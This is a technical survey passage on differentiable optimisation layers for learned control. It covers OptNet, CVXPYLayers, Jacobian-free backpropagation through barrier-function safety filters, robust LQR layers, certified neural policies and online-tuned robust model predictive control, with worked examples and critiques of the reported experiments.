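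The gradient is also hard to compute accurately near a kink. General solvers keep the inactive limits and differentiate the condition $\lambda_i(C\tilde u-d)_i=0$ directly, which gives each limit a row in a larger linear system. Both coefficients in that row, $\lambda_i$ and $(C\tilde u-d)_i$, are zero at a kink, so the system has no unique solution. At a proposal of $u_1=1.001$, the non-zero coefficient is only 0.001, and dividing by it amplifies rounding errors.

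### From OptNet to general-purpose layers

Amos and Kolter turned this calculation into a neural network layer. The layer's input can set any part of a quadratic program, and its output is the program's solution. The backward pass, which carries the gradient from the loss towards the input, solves one linear system without building a Jacobian. The right-hand side of that system is the gradient arriving from the loss. An interior-point solver, which approaches the solution from inside the constraints, has already factorised nearly the same matrix in its last iteration. Factorising takes cubic time but reusing the factors takes only quadratic time, so computing the gradient adds almost no computation.

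The forward pass took most of the computation. Amos and Kolter wrote a solver that handles a batch of small problems at once on a graphics processor. For 128 programs with 100 variables and 100 constraints each, it took 0.18 seconds on average, against 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. They still put the practical limit at about 1,000 dimensions, and well below that for real-time use. In one demonstration, the layer learned most of the rules of 4×4 Sudoku from solved puzzles alone. This result is impressive, but learned constraints are a concern in a safety filter, where they should come from a proof.

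A year later, *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) extended the idea to model predictive control. With nonlinear dynamics the planning problem is not convex, so the controller solves a series of convex approximations until the plan stops changing. The method then differentiates the KKT conditions of the final approximation. On simulated pendulum and cartpole tasks, it learned the controller's cost function and dynamics end to end by imitating an expert, using much less data than a generic neural network needed.

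Both methods required users to write their problem in a rigid form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVXPYLayers, a package that automates the conversion. Users state a convex problem in ordinary notation, and the software splits it into three maps. The first turns the parameters into the data of a standard problem, the second solves that problem, and the third turns the solution back into the original variables. The first and third maps are linear plus a constant, so their derivatives are fixed matrices, and only the solver's derivative remains to be computed for the chain rule.

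For this to work, the problem has to follow a grammar called disciplined parametrized programming. The grammar lets a parameter multiply a variable, as in $Cv\le d$ with $C$ and $d$ as parameters, but not another parameter. If the limit is a trainable gain times a measured distance, the network has to compute that product first and pass it to the layer as a single number.

Agrawal and colleagues also assume that the solution is unique. When the linear system for the derivative cannot be inverted, their software returns a least-squares solution, which they call a heuristic. For the KKT equations of the half-plane at its kink, the smallest least-squares solution gives a derivative with 0.5 and 1 on the diagonal. This derivative happens to lie in the Clarke set, but it does not describe the effect of either a slightly faster or a slightly slower proposal.

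### Three backward passes

Many solvers repeat one operation $T$ until its output $y$, which contains the action and any auxiliary variables, stops changing. The solver computes $y_{k+1}=T(y_k,\theta)$, where $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy network that made the proposal, and stops near a fixed point $y^\star=T(y^\star,\theta)$.

Unrolling treats every iteration as a layer of the network and applies the chain rule to each:

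$$\frac{\mathrm dy_{k+1}}{\mathrm d\theta}=\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\frac{\mathrm dy_k}{\mathrm d\theta}+\frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}$$

Differentiating through the solver's iterations gives the exact derivative of what the solver computed, even if it stopped early. But ordinary backpropagation must store every iteration, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of iterations.

Implicit differentiation ignores the path and differentiates the fixed-point equation:

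$$\frac{\mathrm dy^\star}{\mathrm d\theta}=\left(I-\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}$$

The KKT calculation above applies the same idea to a different equation. The memory and time needed for the backward pass no longer depend on the number of forward iterations. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes a recent family of solvers whose backward pass is one linear solve, however many iterations the forward pass took. But the linear system can be large, and it can be badly conditioned near a kink.

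Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces the inverse matrix by the identity:

$$\frac{\mathrm dy^\star}{\mathrm d\theta}\approx\frac{\partial T}{\partial\theta}$$

This takes little code. The solver runs to the fixed point without recording its operations, then performs one more iteration with recording switched on, and ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient through that iteration. *JFB* (Wu Fung, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for image classifiers that compute their output as a fixed point. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, it cut the time per training epoch from 531 seconds with the exact formula to 147 seconds. Accuracy rose from 87.9 to 93.7 per cent. However, the network trained with the exact formula had to omit batch normalisation, a common stabilising step, because its linear solves failed to converge with it.

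The inverse matrix is also the sum of an infinite series, $I+\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}+\left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial y}\right)^2+\dots$, if $T$ is a contraction, meaning that each application brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor. Jacobian-free backpropagation keeps only the first term. Wu Fung and colleagues prove that the result still points downhill on the loss if $T$ is a contraction and the derivative with respect to the parameters is well conditioned. Training worked in their experiments even though they didn't enforce the second condition.

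### What the shortcut does at an active limit

Li and colleagues apply Jacobian-free backpropagation to barrier-function filters. They first rewrite each limit as an equation with a slack variable $s$, which measures the distance to the limit. The half-plane becomes $u_1+s=1$ with $s\ge0$. Davis–Yin splitting then alternates between a small step towards the proposed action and two easy projections, one that sets negative slacks to zero and one that restores the equation. Li and colleagues use a step size of 0.5.

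Working through their formula for the half-plane shows what the approximation does. The exact Jacobian at the proposal $(3,\,0.5)$ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal. The approximation gives

$$\frac{\partial\tilde u}{\partial u}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The approximation halves the gradient in the free direction and passes on a quarter of the gradient in the blocked direction, where the exact answer is zero. It gives the same matrix when the limit is inactive, although the exact Jacobian is then the identity. Keeping more terms of the series reduces the error. With four terms, the diagonal entries are about 0.01 for the blocked direction and 0.94 for the free direction.

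The halving is harmless, since an optimiser that adapts its step size largely compensates for it. The blocked direction matters more because, if a higher $u_1$ would lower the loss, training keeps raising a proposal that the filter has already cut back, and the executed action doesn't change.

Updating the network to change a blocked component of the action is usually just wasted, but it can do harm when the same weights also influence the free component. Suppose the loss gradient is ten times larger for the blocked component than for the free one. A weight change meant to adjust the blocked component has no effect on it after filtering, and if that change moves the free component the wrong way, the loss goes up. The proofs therefore need the network's derivative to be well conditioned, which limits how strongly the two components can be coupled.

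### Training with up to 1,200 state dimensions

Li and colleagues tested the approach on six simulated tasks in which one network steers a group of agents past obstacles to given targets. The simplest agents are single integrators, which are points whose velocity the network sets. Others are double integrators, whose acceleration it sets, and quadcopters, which have nonlinear dynamics with 12 states and 4 actions each. Each trajectory has 50 time steps and each gradient step uses 32 trajectories, so one gradient step requires at least 1,600 projections.

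For 100 quadcopters and three obstacles there are $m=400$ actions, $c=300$ constraints and $p=604{,}432$ network weights. Li and colleagues give the cost of the gradient per time step of each trajectory as

$$O\left((m+c)^3+(m+c)^2p\right)\ \text{for implicit differentiation},\qquad O\left((m+c)\,p\right)\ \text{for the shortcut}$$

With these numbers, the shortcut takes about 1/700 of the computation. The formulas assume that the program builds a matrix with one column per network weight. Backpropagation can avoid building this matrix by carrying a single vector backwards, as OptNet does. Even then, the cubic term remains, at about 343 million operations for each of the 1,600 projections.

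The comparison included both unrolling the same splitting solver and implicit differentiation with CVXPYLayers. Because CVXPYLayers often reported infeasible problems, Li and colleagues also ran it with relaxed limits, which let the solver violate a constraint but add a large penalty when it does. That version trains more stably but no longer enforces hard limits. Each cell below gives the running cost, which is mostly control effort, followed by the terminal cost, which is half the squared distance from the target state. Lower is better for both.

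| Task | States, actions | Jacobian-free | Unrolling | Implicit | Implicit, relaxed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 single integrators | 150, 150 | 82.28 / 0.749 | 117.70 / 15.0 | 75.87 / 0.128 | 76.28 / 0.124 |
| 1 double integrator | 4, 2 | 0.14 / 0.0049 | 0.36 / 1.01 | 0.23 / 0.0013 | 0.33 / 0.0006 |
| 6 double integrators | 24, 12 | 5.19 / 0.0132 | 5.92 / 0.106 | 5.46 / 0.0006 | 5.39 / 0.0006 |
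| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.14 / 0.123 | 23.75 / 0.066 | failed | 25.40 / 0.032 |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172.07 / 0.182 | 173.60 / 0.888 | failed | failed |
| 100 quadcopters | 1200, 400 | 795.33 / 1.66 | failed | failed | failed |

Only Jacobian-free training completed all six tasks, and it had the shortest time per epoch in every comparison. With 30 quadcopters it used 235 megabytes of graphics memory, against about 4,000 for unrolling and 2,240 for implicit differentiation. Implicit differentiation failed at this size despite using far less than the 16-gigabyte limit, so the cause must have been numerical. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to badly conditioned KKT systems, whose errors grow as the gradient passes through 50 time steps. With 100 quadcopters, unrolling ran out of graphics memory, as CVXPYLayers did.

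On the smaller tasks, however, implicit differentiation with hard limits had a terminal cost between 4 and 21 times lower than the shortcut's wherever it converged. For the 50 single integrators, its running cost was lower too. If the terminal costs in that task are spread evenly over the agents, each agent misses the target by about 0.17 with the shortcut and 0.07 with implicit differentiation, where the obstacles have radii of 0.5 and 0.7. Implicit differentiation also used less graphics memory there, 122 megabytes against 565, but far more main memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CVXPYLayers is often accurate and fast enough for small problems.

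Unrolling's weak results are odd, because it computes exact gradients through the same solver. Li and colleagues do not isolate the cause. The solver may take up to 5,000 iterations per projection, and a chain of derivatives that long can easily become unstable. Random variation also makes small gaps in the table hard to interpret. With 30 quadcopters, the shortcut's running cost was 174 ± 16 over several random seeds, so its lead of 1.5 over unrolling means little.

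The barrier values stayed above zero in the trajectories that Li and colleagues checked after training. But their filter stops iterating at a tolerance of 0.005, so it meets the constraints only approximately at each step. It also relies on known dynamics, including a given, fixed mass for the quadcopters. The same equations of motion define the limits and carry the gradient from one time step to the next, so an error in the model distorts both.

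### How much the size of the problem proves

The projection is large, but it may split into smaller problems that are easier to solve. Li and colleagues count one constraint for each pair of an agent and an obstacle, which implies that no constraint involves two agents at once. If so, the projection for 100 quadcopters splits into 100 separate problems, each with 4 actions and 3 constraints. Solving them separately reduces the total for the cubic terms from 343 million operations to about 34,000. Constraints that keep the quadcopters away from each other would link the problems and make a harder test. The policy network still has to handle the full size, since it takes all 1,200 state variables as input at once.

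Li and colleagues prove that the splitting operation is a contraction and that the approximate gradient gives a descent direction for every Clarke generalized gradient, so training approaches a stationary point. They describe this as the first such proof for policies with embedded non-smooth projection layers. Among other conditions, the proof requires the constraint matrix $C$ to have full row rank in every state, so that all the limits are independent, while the KKT derivation requires this only for the active limits.

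A single double integrator with three obstacles has three constraints but only two actions, and three rows of two numbers can't be linearly independent. Both double-integrator tasks therefore fall outside the theorem. Training succeeded on them anyway, which suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. The proof also treats training as a continuous flow, whereas the experiments took discrete steps with the Adam optimiser. In measurements during training, the approximate gradient always had a positive inner product with the unrolled one, which supports the approximation more directly.

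### Faster and more robust implicit layers

The experiments compare the shortcut with one implementation of implicit differentiation, and newer solvers address several of that implementation's weaknesses. The 2019 version of CVXPYLayers converts each problem into a form with a linear objective, so the squared distance in a projection has to be rewritten as an extra constraint. *Differentiating Through a Quadratic Cone Program* (Healey, Nobel and Boyd, 2025) derives a way to differentiate problems that keep their quadratic objective. The accompanying package runs on CPUs and GPUs, and the GPU version is faster for larger problems.

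For robot learning, the number of problems often matters more than the size of each. Song, Schwan and colleagues (2026) built *CuPIQP* to solve up to 16,384 quadratic programs at once while keeping all the data on the graphics processor. The solver decides when to stop on each problem separately and gives each its own status, so it can report which states have no safe action. In one end-to-end learning task, training with CuPIQP was 4.6 times faster than with QPAX and 7.8 times faster than with Moreau, two other differentiable solvers.

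CuPIQP also adds small numbers to the diagonal of the KKT matrix, which keeps the matrix invertible even with dependent limits or at a kink but makes the derivative slightly inexact. Linghu, Liu and Deng (2026) accept a small error for a similar reason in *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*. They let any solver compute the action and, for the backward pass only, replace the hard limits with a smooth penalty with weight $\alpha$ and smoothing width $\delta$. The linear system then has one row per action dimension and none for the constraints.

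For the half-plane, their formula gives the blocked component a derivative of

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha/(4\delta)}$$

The weight $\alpha$ must exceed the multiplier, which is 2. With $\alpha=4$, the derivative is about 0.09 at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.01 at $\delta=0.01$. Linghu and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as $\delta$ goes to zero, given independent active limits and strict complementarity. This error can be adjusted through $\delta$, unlike the error of the Jacobian-free shortcut.

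Even with better solvers, an optimisation layer takes more computation than an ordinary one. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) uses differentiable model predictive control as the last layer of a driving policy and solves large batches on a graphics processor with the WarpMPC package. The forward pass still takes more computation than that of a simple neural network.

Li and colleagues point out that any solver can compute the projection that gives the safe action, and that one splitting step afterward is enough for the Jacobian-free backward pass. A batched solver could therefore work with either Jacobian-free or implicit differentiation. Testing both on the 100 quadcopters, with the same forward solver and a separate projection for each agent, would show whether implicit differentiation failed because of the method or the software.

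## How have robust controllers been made into trainable layers?

A robust controller computes an action, or the feedback gain that produces it, from a nominal model, cost weights and an uncertainty set, whereas a safety filter corrects an action that a network has already proposed. If the controller's computation is a differentiable layer, training on the task loss can adjust any of these inputs, including the uncertainty set on which the controller's robustness proof depends. The published designs differ mainly in which inputs they train.

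### From worst-case cost to a semidefinite program

Vien and Neumann open all of them. Their robust LQR layer returns a gain $K$ for the policy $u=Kx$, and its parameters are the nominal matrices $\bar A$ and $\bar B$, the cost weights $Q$ and $R$, the noise level $\sigma$, and the matrix $D$ that sets the shape of the ellipsoid. The layer minimises the worst-case average cost over an infinite horizon. For a single known system, that average depends only on the second moments of state and action:

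$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\right)=\operatorname{tr}\left(\begin{pmatrix}Q&0\\0&R\end{pmatrix}\Xi\right),\qquad \Xi=\begin{pmatrix}W&Z\\Z^\top&Y\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $W$ is the long-run covariance of the state, $Z=WK^\top$ and $Y=KWK^\top$. Treating $Z$ and $Y$ as free variables makes the problem convex, as in the dual controller of Umenberger and colleagues, but without its exploration noise.

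Let $M=[\bar A\ \bar B]$ be the nominal model and $X$ the model error, so that $[A\ B]=M-X^\top$. The ellipsoid contains every error with $X^\top DX\preceq I$. For each of these models, the covariance has to satisfy

$$W-[A\ B]\,\Xi\,[A\ B]^\top-\sigma^2I\succeq0$$

The theorem by Luo, Sturm and Zhang replaces these infinitely many conditions. They all hold exactly when some number $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

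$$W-[A\ B]\,\Xi\,[A\ B]^\top-\sigma^2I-\lambda\left(I-X^\top DX\right)\succeq0$$

for every error $X$, whether inside the ellipsoid or not. Inside it, the bracket is never negative, so the original condition follows. The new condition no longer mentions the ellipsoid's boundary. It requires a quadratic expression in $X$ to be non-negative everywhere, which is a condition on a single matrix. The layer therefore solves

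$$\min_{\Xi,\,\lambda\ge0}\ \operatorname{tr}\left(\begin{pmatrix}Q&0\\0&R\end{pmatrix}\Xi\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\begin{pmatrix}I&\sigma I&0\\ \sigma I&W-M\Xi M^\top-\lambda I&M\Xi\\0&\Xi M^\top&\lambda D-\Xi\end{pmatrix}\succeq0$$

and recovers the gain as $K=Z^\top W^{-1}$.

In the lane example, where $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.5 and the steering is $u=-kx$, the solution is $k\approx0.84$, $W\approx1.77$ and $\lambda\approx0.35$. The expression that must be non-negative is then zero at $a=1.5$ and positive for every other $a$, so the most unstable load determines the gain.

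Vien and Neumann's printed program omits the term $-\lambda I$, which the theorem requires and Umenberger and colleagues include. Without it, $\lambda$ could grow without limit or penalty, so the block $\lambda D-\Xi$ would no longer restrict the solution and the ellipsoid would not affect the gain. The omission is probably a misprint, because the robust layer behaved very differently from a non-robust version in the experiments, but anyone implementing the layer from the paper will need to restore the term.

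For the derivative, Vien and Neumann use CVXPYLayers. Its grammar doesn't allow the product $M\Xi M^\top$, because a parameter appears on both sides of the variable. They introduce an extra variable $S=\Xi M^\top$, after which every product contains one parameter and one variable. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial K}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial\theta},\qquad \mathrm dK=\mathrm dZ^\top\,W^{-1}-K\,\mathrm dW\,W^{-1}$$

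where $\theta$ stands for all the layer's parameters. The formula in the paper mentions only the dependence on $W$, but $K$ also depends on $Z$, and an implementation needs both terms.

### What the gradient can change

A derivative can exist for every parameter and still contain little information about some of them. The noise level is an extreme case, because the gradient for $\sigma$ through the gain is exactly zero. If $\sigma^2$ doubles while $D$ stays the same, doubling $\Xi$ and $\lambda$ gives the new solution. $Z$ and $W$ double together, so $K=Z^\top W^{-1}$ does not change. In the original dual controller, the noise level matters because noisier data give a wider ellipsoid, but the layer removes this dependence by making $D$ a free parameter.

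The nominal model and the ellipsoid do affect the gain, but the loss may be unable to tell them apart. In the lane example, only the upper end of the interval matters, which is the nominal value 1.2 plus the half-width 0.3. Implicit differentiation of the optimality condition gives

$$\frac{\partial k}{\partial\bar a}=\frac{\partial k}{\partial r}\approx1.43$$

where $\bar a$ is the nominal value and $r$ is the half-width. A learner with $\bar a=1.3$ and $r=0.2$ therefore steers exactly like an expert with $\bar a=1.2$ and $r=0.3$. If the loss compares only their steering, it cannot reveal that the learner has the wrong model and too narrow an interval. With three states and three actions, the gain has 9 entries and the nominal matrices have 18, so there is even more room for such coincidences.

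Training only the cost weights, with the interval fixed, keeps the proof but restricts what the layer can learn. In the lane example, penalizing steering effort more lowers the gain, but never below $1.5-1/1.5\approx0.83$, and penalizing it less raises the gain to at most 1.2. No choice of weights produces the gain of 0.2 that suits loads with $a$ close to 1. Training can reach that gain only by changing the model or the interval, and the data must support that change.

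### How the layer performed

In their imitation experiments, Vien and Neumann generated random systems with three states and three actions, and used a robust LQR controller as the expert. They trained the learner to reproduce the expert's trajectories, with the cost weights and noise level known. The comparison included two layers without an uncertainty set. One was mpc.pytorch, the software for the 2018 differentiable predictive controller. The other was a simpler layer of their own, which solves the ordinary LQR problem as a semidefinite program.

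They ran two versions of the task and averaged the results for each over ten random seeds. The costs below come from running the final controllers for 50 steps on the true system.

| What the robust layer had to learn | mpc.pytorch | LQR layer | Robust LQR layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uncertainty set; nominal model known | 44.1 ± 1.6 | 41.2 ± 1.4 | 10.9 ± 0.5 |
| The nominal model; uncertainty set known | 124.5 ± 10.2 | 67.4 ± 18.7 | 11.8 ± 2.3 |

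When the robust layer learned the uncertainty set, its cost was about a quarter of the two baselines' and matched that of the best worst-case policy for the true model. But the baselines had nothing to train in that version, because they already had the correct nominal model and could not represent uncertainty. The comparison therefore measures the value of a robust controller in a very uncertain system more than the value of training one. In the other version, the robust layer received the true uncertainty set, which the baselines could not use.

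Vien and Neumann also credit the semidefinite formulation itself with stabilising the controller. The first row of the table gives little support for this, since 44.1 and 41.2 differ by only about 7 per cent.

The choice of expert also limits the result. The expert was a robust LQR controller, so the layer could match it exactly. The layer could only approximate a human driver, or an expert who brakes harder near a shelf, because neither follows a fixed linear gain.

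The robust layer solved a batch of 128 problems in 1.67 seconds at horizons of both 10 and 100 steps, because it computes one gain for an infinite horizon. On the same batch, mpc.pytorch took 15 seconds at 10 steps and 139.9 seconds at 100. However, a constant gain reacts the same way at every step, so the robust layer can't plan around a limit that matters only in ten steps' time, as a predictive controller can. The semidefinite program guarantees that deviations die out for every model in the ellipsoid, but it places no limits on the state, so the robot could leave its lane before they do.

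In a further experiment without an expert, Vien and Neumann trained every parameter of the layer directly on the control cost for 200 updates, with 64 starting states per update and a horizon of 20 steps. The robust layer had the lowest cost. An LSTM, a neural network with memory, did worse, and a small feedforward network's cost spiked suddenly at times. With a horizon of 100 steps and stronger noise, the feedforward network diverged and the ordinary LQR layer improved only slowly.

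One baseline was a plain gain matrix $K$ that gradient descent adjusted directly, and it diverged. The robust layer also outputs only a gain matrix and can represent the same policies, so its advantage must come from how the parameters map to the gain. Small changes in a free matrix can make the system unstable, while every solution of the semidefinite program stabilises at least the models in its ellipsoid. However, the comparison may be unfair, because the paper is inconsistent about how the baseline was trained. It gives the baseline's step size as 0.0001 with the Adam optimiser, which moves each entry by only about 0.02 in 200 updates, but elsewhere it states that all methods used a different optimiser with tuned settings.

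### A network inside a fixed certificate

The layer's main practical limit is its linear policy, as Vien and Neumann acknowledge. Donti, Roderick and colleagues had avoided this limit a few months earlier in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (2020). They use robust control to compute a certificate once, before training, and let a neural network choose any action that the certificate permits.

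Their systems evolve in continuous time as $\dot x=Ax+Bu+Gw$. The disturbance $w$ can be anything, including an error in the model, as long as its size stays below a known bound. In the simplest case the bound is $\|w\|\le\|Ex\|$ for a known matrix $E$. A semidefinite program finds a linear robust controller together with a matrix $P$ that defines the Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^\top Px$. This function measures how far the system is from its target state, and the system is stable if $V$ always shrinks at a minimum rate:

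$$\dot V(x)\le-\alpha V(x)$$

The linear controller satisfies this condition, but in most states many other actions do too. With the worst disturbance inserted, the condition becomes a single linear limit on the action, $\eta^\top u\le\zeta$, with

$$\eta=2B^\top Px,\qquad \zeta=-x^\top(2PA+\alpha P)x-2\,\|G^\top Px\|\,\|Ex\|$$

Projection onto this half-space has a closed form:

$$\tilde u=u-\frac{\max(0,\ \eta^\top u-\zeta)}{\eta^\top\eta}\,\eta$$

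Neither the forward nor the backward pass needs a solver. The set is never empty, because the linear controller's action always lies in it.

Suppose a robot's sideways deviation follows $\dot x=0.2x+u+w$ with $|w|\le0.3|x|$, and that $P=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$. At $x=10$ centimetres, the limit is $u\le-6$ centimetres per second. If the network outputs $-9$, the layer leaves it unchanged, but it changes an output of $-2$ to $-6$. The minimum correction grows with distance from the centre, and the network can choose any correction at least that strong.

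If the bound on the disturbance also depends on the action, the permitted set is still convex but no longer a half-space. Donti and colleagues wrote their own solver for that case and used implicit differentiation to compute gradients through it.

In their experiments, they added the network's output to the linear robust controller's action before the projection. They trained the network either with a planner that used the true dynamics or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that does not use them. The table gives the average cost under ordinary conditions, then the cost under a disturbance designed to do as much damage as possible within the bound.

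| System | Robust LQR | Projected network, planner | Projected network, PPO | PPO without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, bound independent of action | 253 / 1009 | 69 / 1111 | 33 / 2321 | 21 / unstable |
| Synthetic, bound depends on action | 199 / 1900 | 69 / 1855 | 80 / 1669 | 82 / unstable |
| Cart-pole | 10.2 / 42.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 7.2 / 172.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13.8 / 64.8 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 7.7 / 137.6 |
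| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 | 0.61 / unstable |

Under ordinary conditions, the projected networks beat the linear robust controller on every system, and they stayed stable under the worst disturbance throughout training. The networks without projection became unstable early in training under the same disturbance.

A stable controller can still perform poorly. On the microgrid, the projected networks' cost under attack was eight to nine times that of robust LQR, and on the first synthetic system PPO with projection had more than twice the cost of robust LQR. The proof guarantees that $V$ shrinks, but not that the cost stays below that of robust LQR. Training minimised the average cost, so it did little to prepare the networks for the worst case beyond what the projection enforced.

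For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the proof also applies only near the target state, because only there does the disturbance bound cover the error of the linear approximation. Donti and colleagues therefore started every run in a smaller region, from which the decrease in $V$ keeps the system where the bound holds. The proof also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but the simulations updated the action every 0.01 to 0.05 seconds.

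Unlike the robust LQR layer, this design cannot learn the model or the uncertainty set. The task loss changes only the network's weights, while $P$, $\alpha$ and the disturbance bound stay as the engineer set them, so a bound that was correct before training remains correct afterwards. However, $P$ comes from the design of a linear controller, and a different Lyapunov function might permit actions that this one rules out.

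### Robust predictive control as the policy

Robust model predictive control directly enforces limits such as the edge of a lane, which neither design so far does. It plans several steps ahead and requires every possible trajectory to stay within the limits. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) uses such a controller as the policy in place of a neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters in the controller's model, cost and constraints to improve the real system's performance.

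To check whether an action is in the safe action set, the controller needs the set of all states the system could reach at each future step under some backup policy. Predictive controllers approximate that set with a tree of scenarios, a tube around a planned trajectory, or simple shapes such as ellipsoids.

Training uses the deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic update with an advantage function as the critic. The advantage is the difference in long-term cost between an action and the one the policy would have chosen. It is zero for the policy's own action, so the algorithm has to try other actions to learn which direction lowers the cost.

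Hard constraints interfere with these trials. Suppose the policy already steers at its limit of 1, and exploration adds either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability. The controller can't execute 1.1, so the actual deviations are 0 and $-0.1$. Let the advantage of a deviation $e$ be $ge+\tfrac12he^2$. A least-squares line through zero has the correct slope $g$ when the deviations are symmetric, but the cut-off deviations give a slope of $g-0.05h$. This estimate is wrong whenever the curvature $h$ is nonzero, and it can even have the wrong sign. Gros and Zanon derive corrections for this distortion and compute them with an interior-point method.

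Gros and Zanon differ most from Vien and Neumann in how they treat the uncertainty set. They let the policy gradient change the parameters of the model and the constraints only as long as the controller still accounts for its model's errors. Requiring the set to contain every model the data support would stop the gradient from shrinking the lane robot's interval and let it improve something else. This requirement makes each update harder because the algorithm has to solve a constrained problem instead of taking a plain gradient step. They work out the details for linear robust predictive control and expect the nonlinear extension to be possible but more complex.

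The gradient can also be used to look for bad cases. *Distributionally Safe Reinforcement Learning under Model Uncertainty* (Chriat and Sun, 2023) does this for a barrier-function filter when the disturbance may not follow the assumed distribution. The filter first solves a quadratic program for the closest safe action. Gradient ascent through that program then moves the disturbance, within a fixed distance of its original value, toward where it does the most harm. The size of the uncertainty set is not trainable, so the loss can't shrink it. But gradient ascent can stop at a disturbance that is only locally the worst, and the safety constraint holds on average over the assumed distribution rather than in every case.

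### Tuning a robust controller while it runs

All of these methods train before deployment or over many runs. *Differentiable Robust Model Predictive Control* (Oshin, Almubarak and Theodorou, 2023) instead takes a gradient step at every time step of a single run. It builds on tube-based predictive control, in which a nominal controller plans a trajectory as if there were no disturbances and an ancillary controller steers the real system back towards it. Under suitable assumptions, the real trajectory stays within a tube around the plan, so the plan only has to keep the tube clear of obstacles.

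How wide the tube becomes depends on the cost weights of both controllers, and engineers usually find these by trial and error. Oshin and colleagues tune them with the loss

$$L=\|x^*-\bar x\|^2+\|b^*\|^2$$

Here $\bar x$ is the nominal plan, $x^*$ is the trajectory that the ancillary controller predicts from the real current state, and $b^*$ is a barrier state that grows as the trajectory approaches an obstacle. At each time step, the algorithm solves both planning problems, computes the gradient of $L$, updates the weights and executes the first action.

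The gradient has to be quick to compute for this to work in real time. As in OptNet, the backward pass reuses the matrix from the solver's last step. Solving the linear system backwards in time takes computation proportional to the planning horizon. Oshin and colleagues also show that the 2018 differentiable predictive controller is a special case of their method that omits the second derivatives of the dynamics. In tests on a simulated quadrotor, the error in the 2018 controller's gradient hardly fell as the planner approached the optimal solution, while the full method's error did fall.

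They compared the tuned controller with the same tube controller with fixed weights, in 50 simulated runs per system:

| System | Fixed weights: reached target / violated limits | Tuned online: reached target / violated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins vehicle (a simple car model) | 14% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Quadrotor | 14% / 20% | 76% / 4% |
| Robot arm | 0% / 56% | 78% / 10% |
| Cheetah | 26% / 4% | 70% / 0% |
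| Quadruped | 20% / 0% | 64% / 0% |

Online tuning helped on every system, often by a lot. On the Robotarium, a laboratory platform for mobile robots, a fixed controller designed for stationary obstacles came too close to moving ones in all ten attempts. The tuned controller adapted and reached the target, running at more than 50 updates per second.

The fixed controller was a weak baseline, however, because the nominal planner was tuned for conditions without disturbances and neither method received further tuning before the test. A fixed controller that an engineer had tuned for these disturbances might have narrowed the gap.

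The violations show that this is not a hard guarantee. A true barrier such as $1/h$ becomes infinite at the edge of the safe region, where $h=0$, and a planner that starts outside that region has no solution. Oshin and colleagues therefore replace the barrier with a quadratic curve when $h$ falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the relaxed barrier equals 30 at the edge and 70 at $h=-0.1$, so a collision is heavily penalised but still permitted. The threshold and the barrier's weight in the cost function are also tunable, so the safety margin depends on the loss rather than on a bound on the disturbance. Even results without any violation leave some doubt, because a controller that fails in 5 per cent of runs has about an 8 per cent chance of completing 50 runs without a failure.

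For the cheetah and the quadruped, Oshin and colleagues used a loss that compared only the forward position with the plan, because when every state counted equally, the ancillary controller tended to settle into a stable posture without finishing the task. They also kept the nominal planner's final cost fixed so that tuning could not remove the goal.

### Planning what to learn

Robust dual control plans exploration to reduce uncertainty, but the robust LQR layer leaves this planning out. The designs by Donti and colleagues and by Oshin and colleagues don't plan exploration either. Donti and colleagues never update their disturbance bound, and Oshin and colleagues leave learning the uncertainty to future work. Gros and Zanon's method explores to estimate a gradient, not to shrink the uncertainty set.

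A layer that solves a semidefinite program could in principle plan exploration. *Structured exploration in the finite horizon linear quadratic dual control problem* (2019) formulates the nominal, robust and dual control problems as semidefinite programs. In the dual problem, the controller reduces an ellipsoidal uncertainty set while minimising the worst-case cost. The multi-epoch program of Umenberger and colleagues is also semidefinite. The method used to differentiate Vien and Neumann's program can, in principle, differentiate these too.

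In Umenberger and colleagues' version, the program treats the numbers $\lambda$ for later epochs as constants, but a preliminary calculation chooses them from the current data. This calculation first finds the best policy without exploration, then computes which values of $\lambda$ give the lowest predicted cost if that policy continues. A layer that ignored this calculation when differentiating would return only an approximate gradient. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of epochs in the plan, which was ten in their simulations.

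The lane example illustrates the trade-off such a gradient would capture. Suppose the true value of $a$ is 1 and the robot steers with a gain of 0.84. Without exploration, its data at the end of the current epoch will have a sum of squared deviations of 43, which gives the interval from 0.9 to 1.5. Raising that sum by 1 reduces the interval's half-width by about 0.0035. The next gain then falls by $1.43\times0.0035\approx0.005$, and the average cost per step falls by about 0.74.

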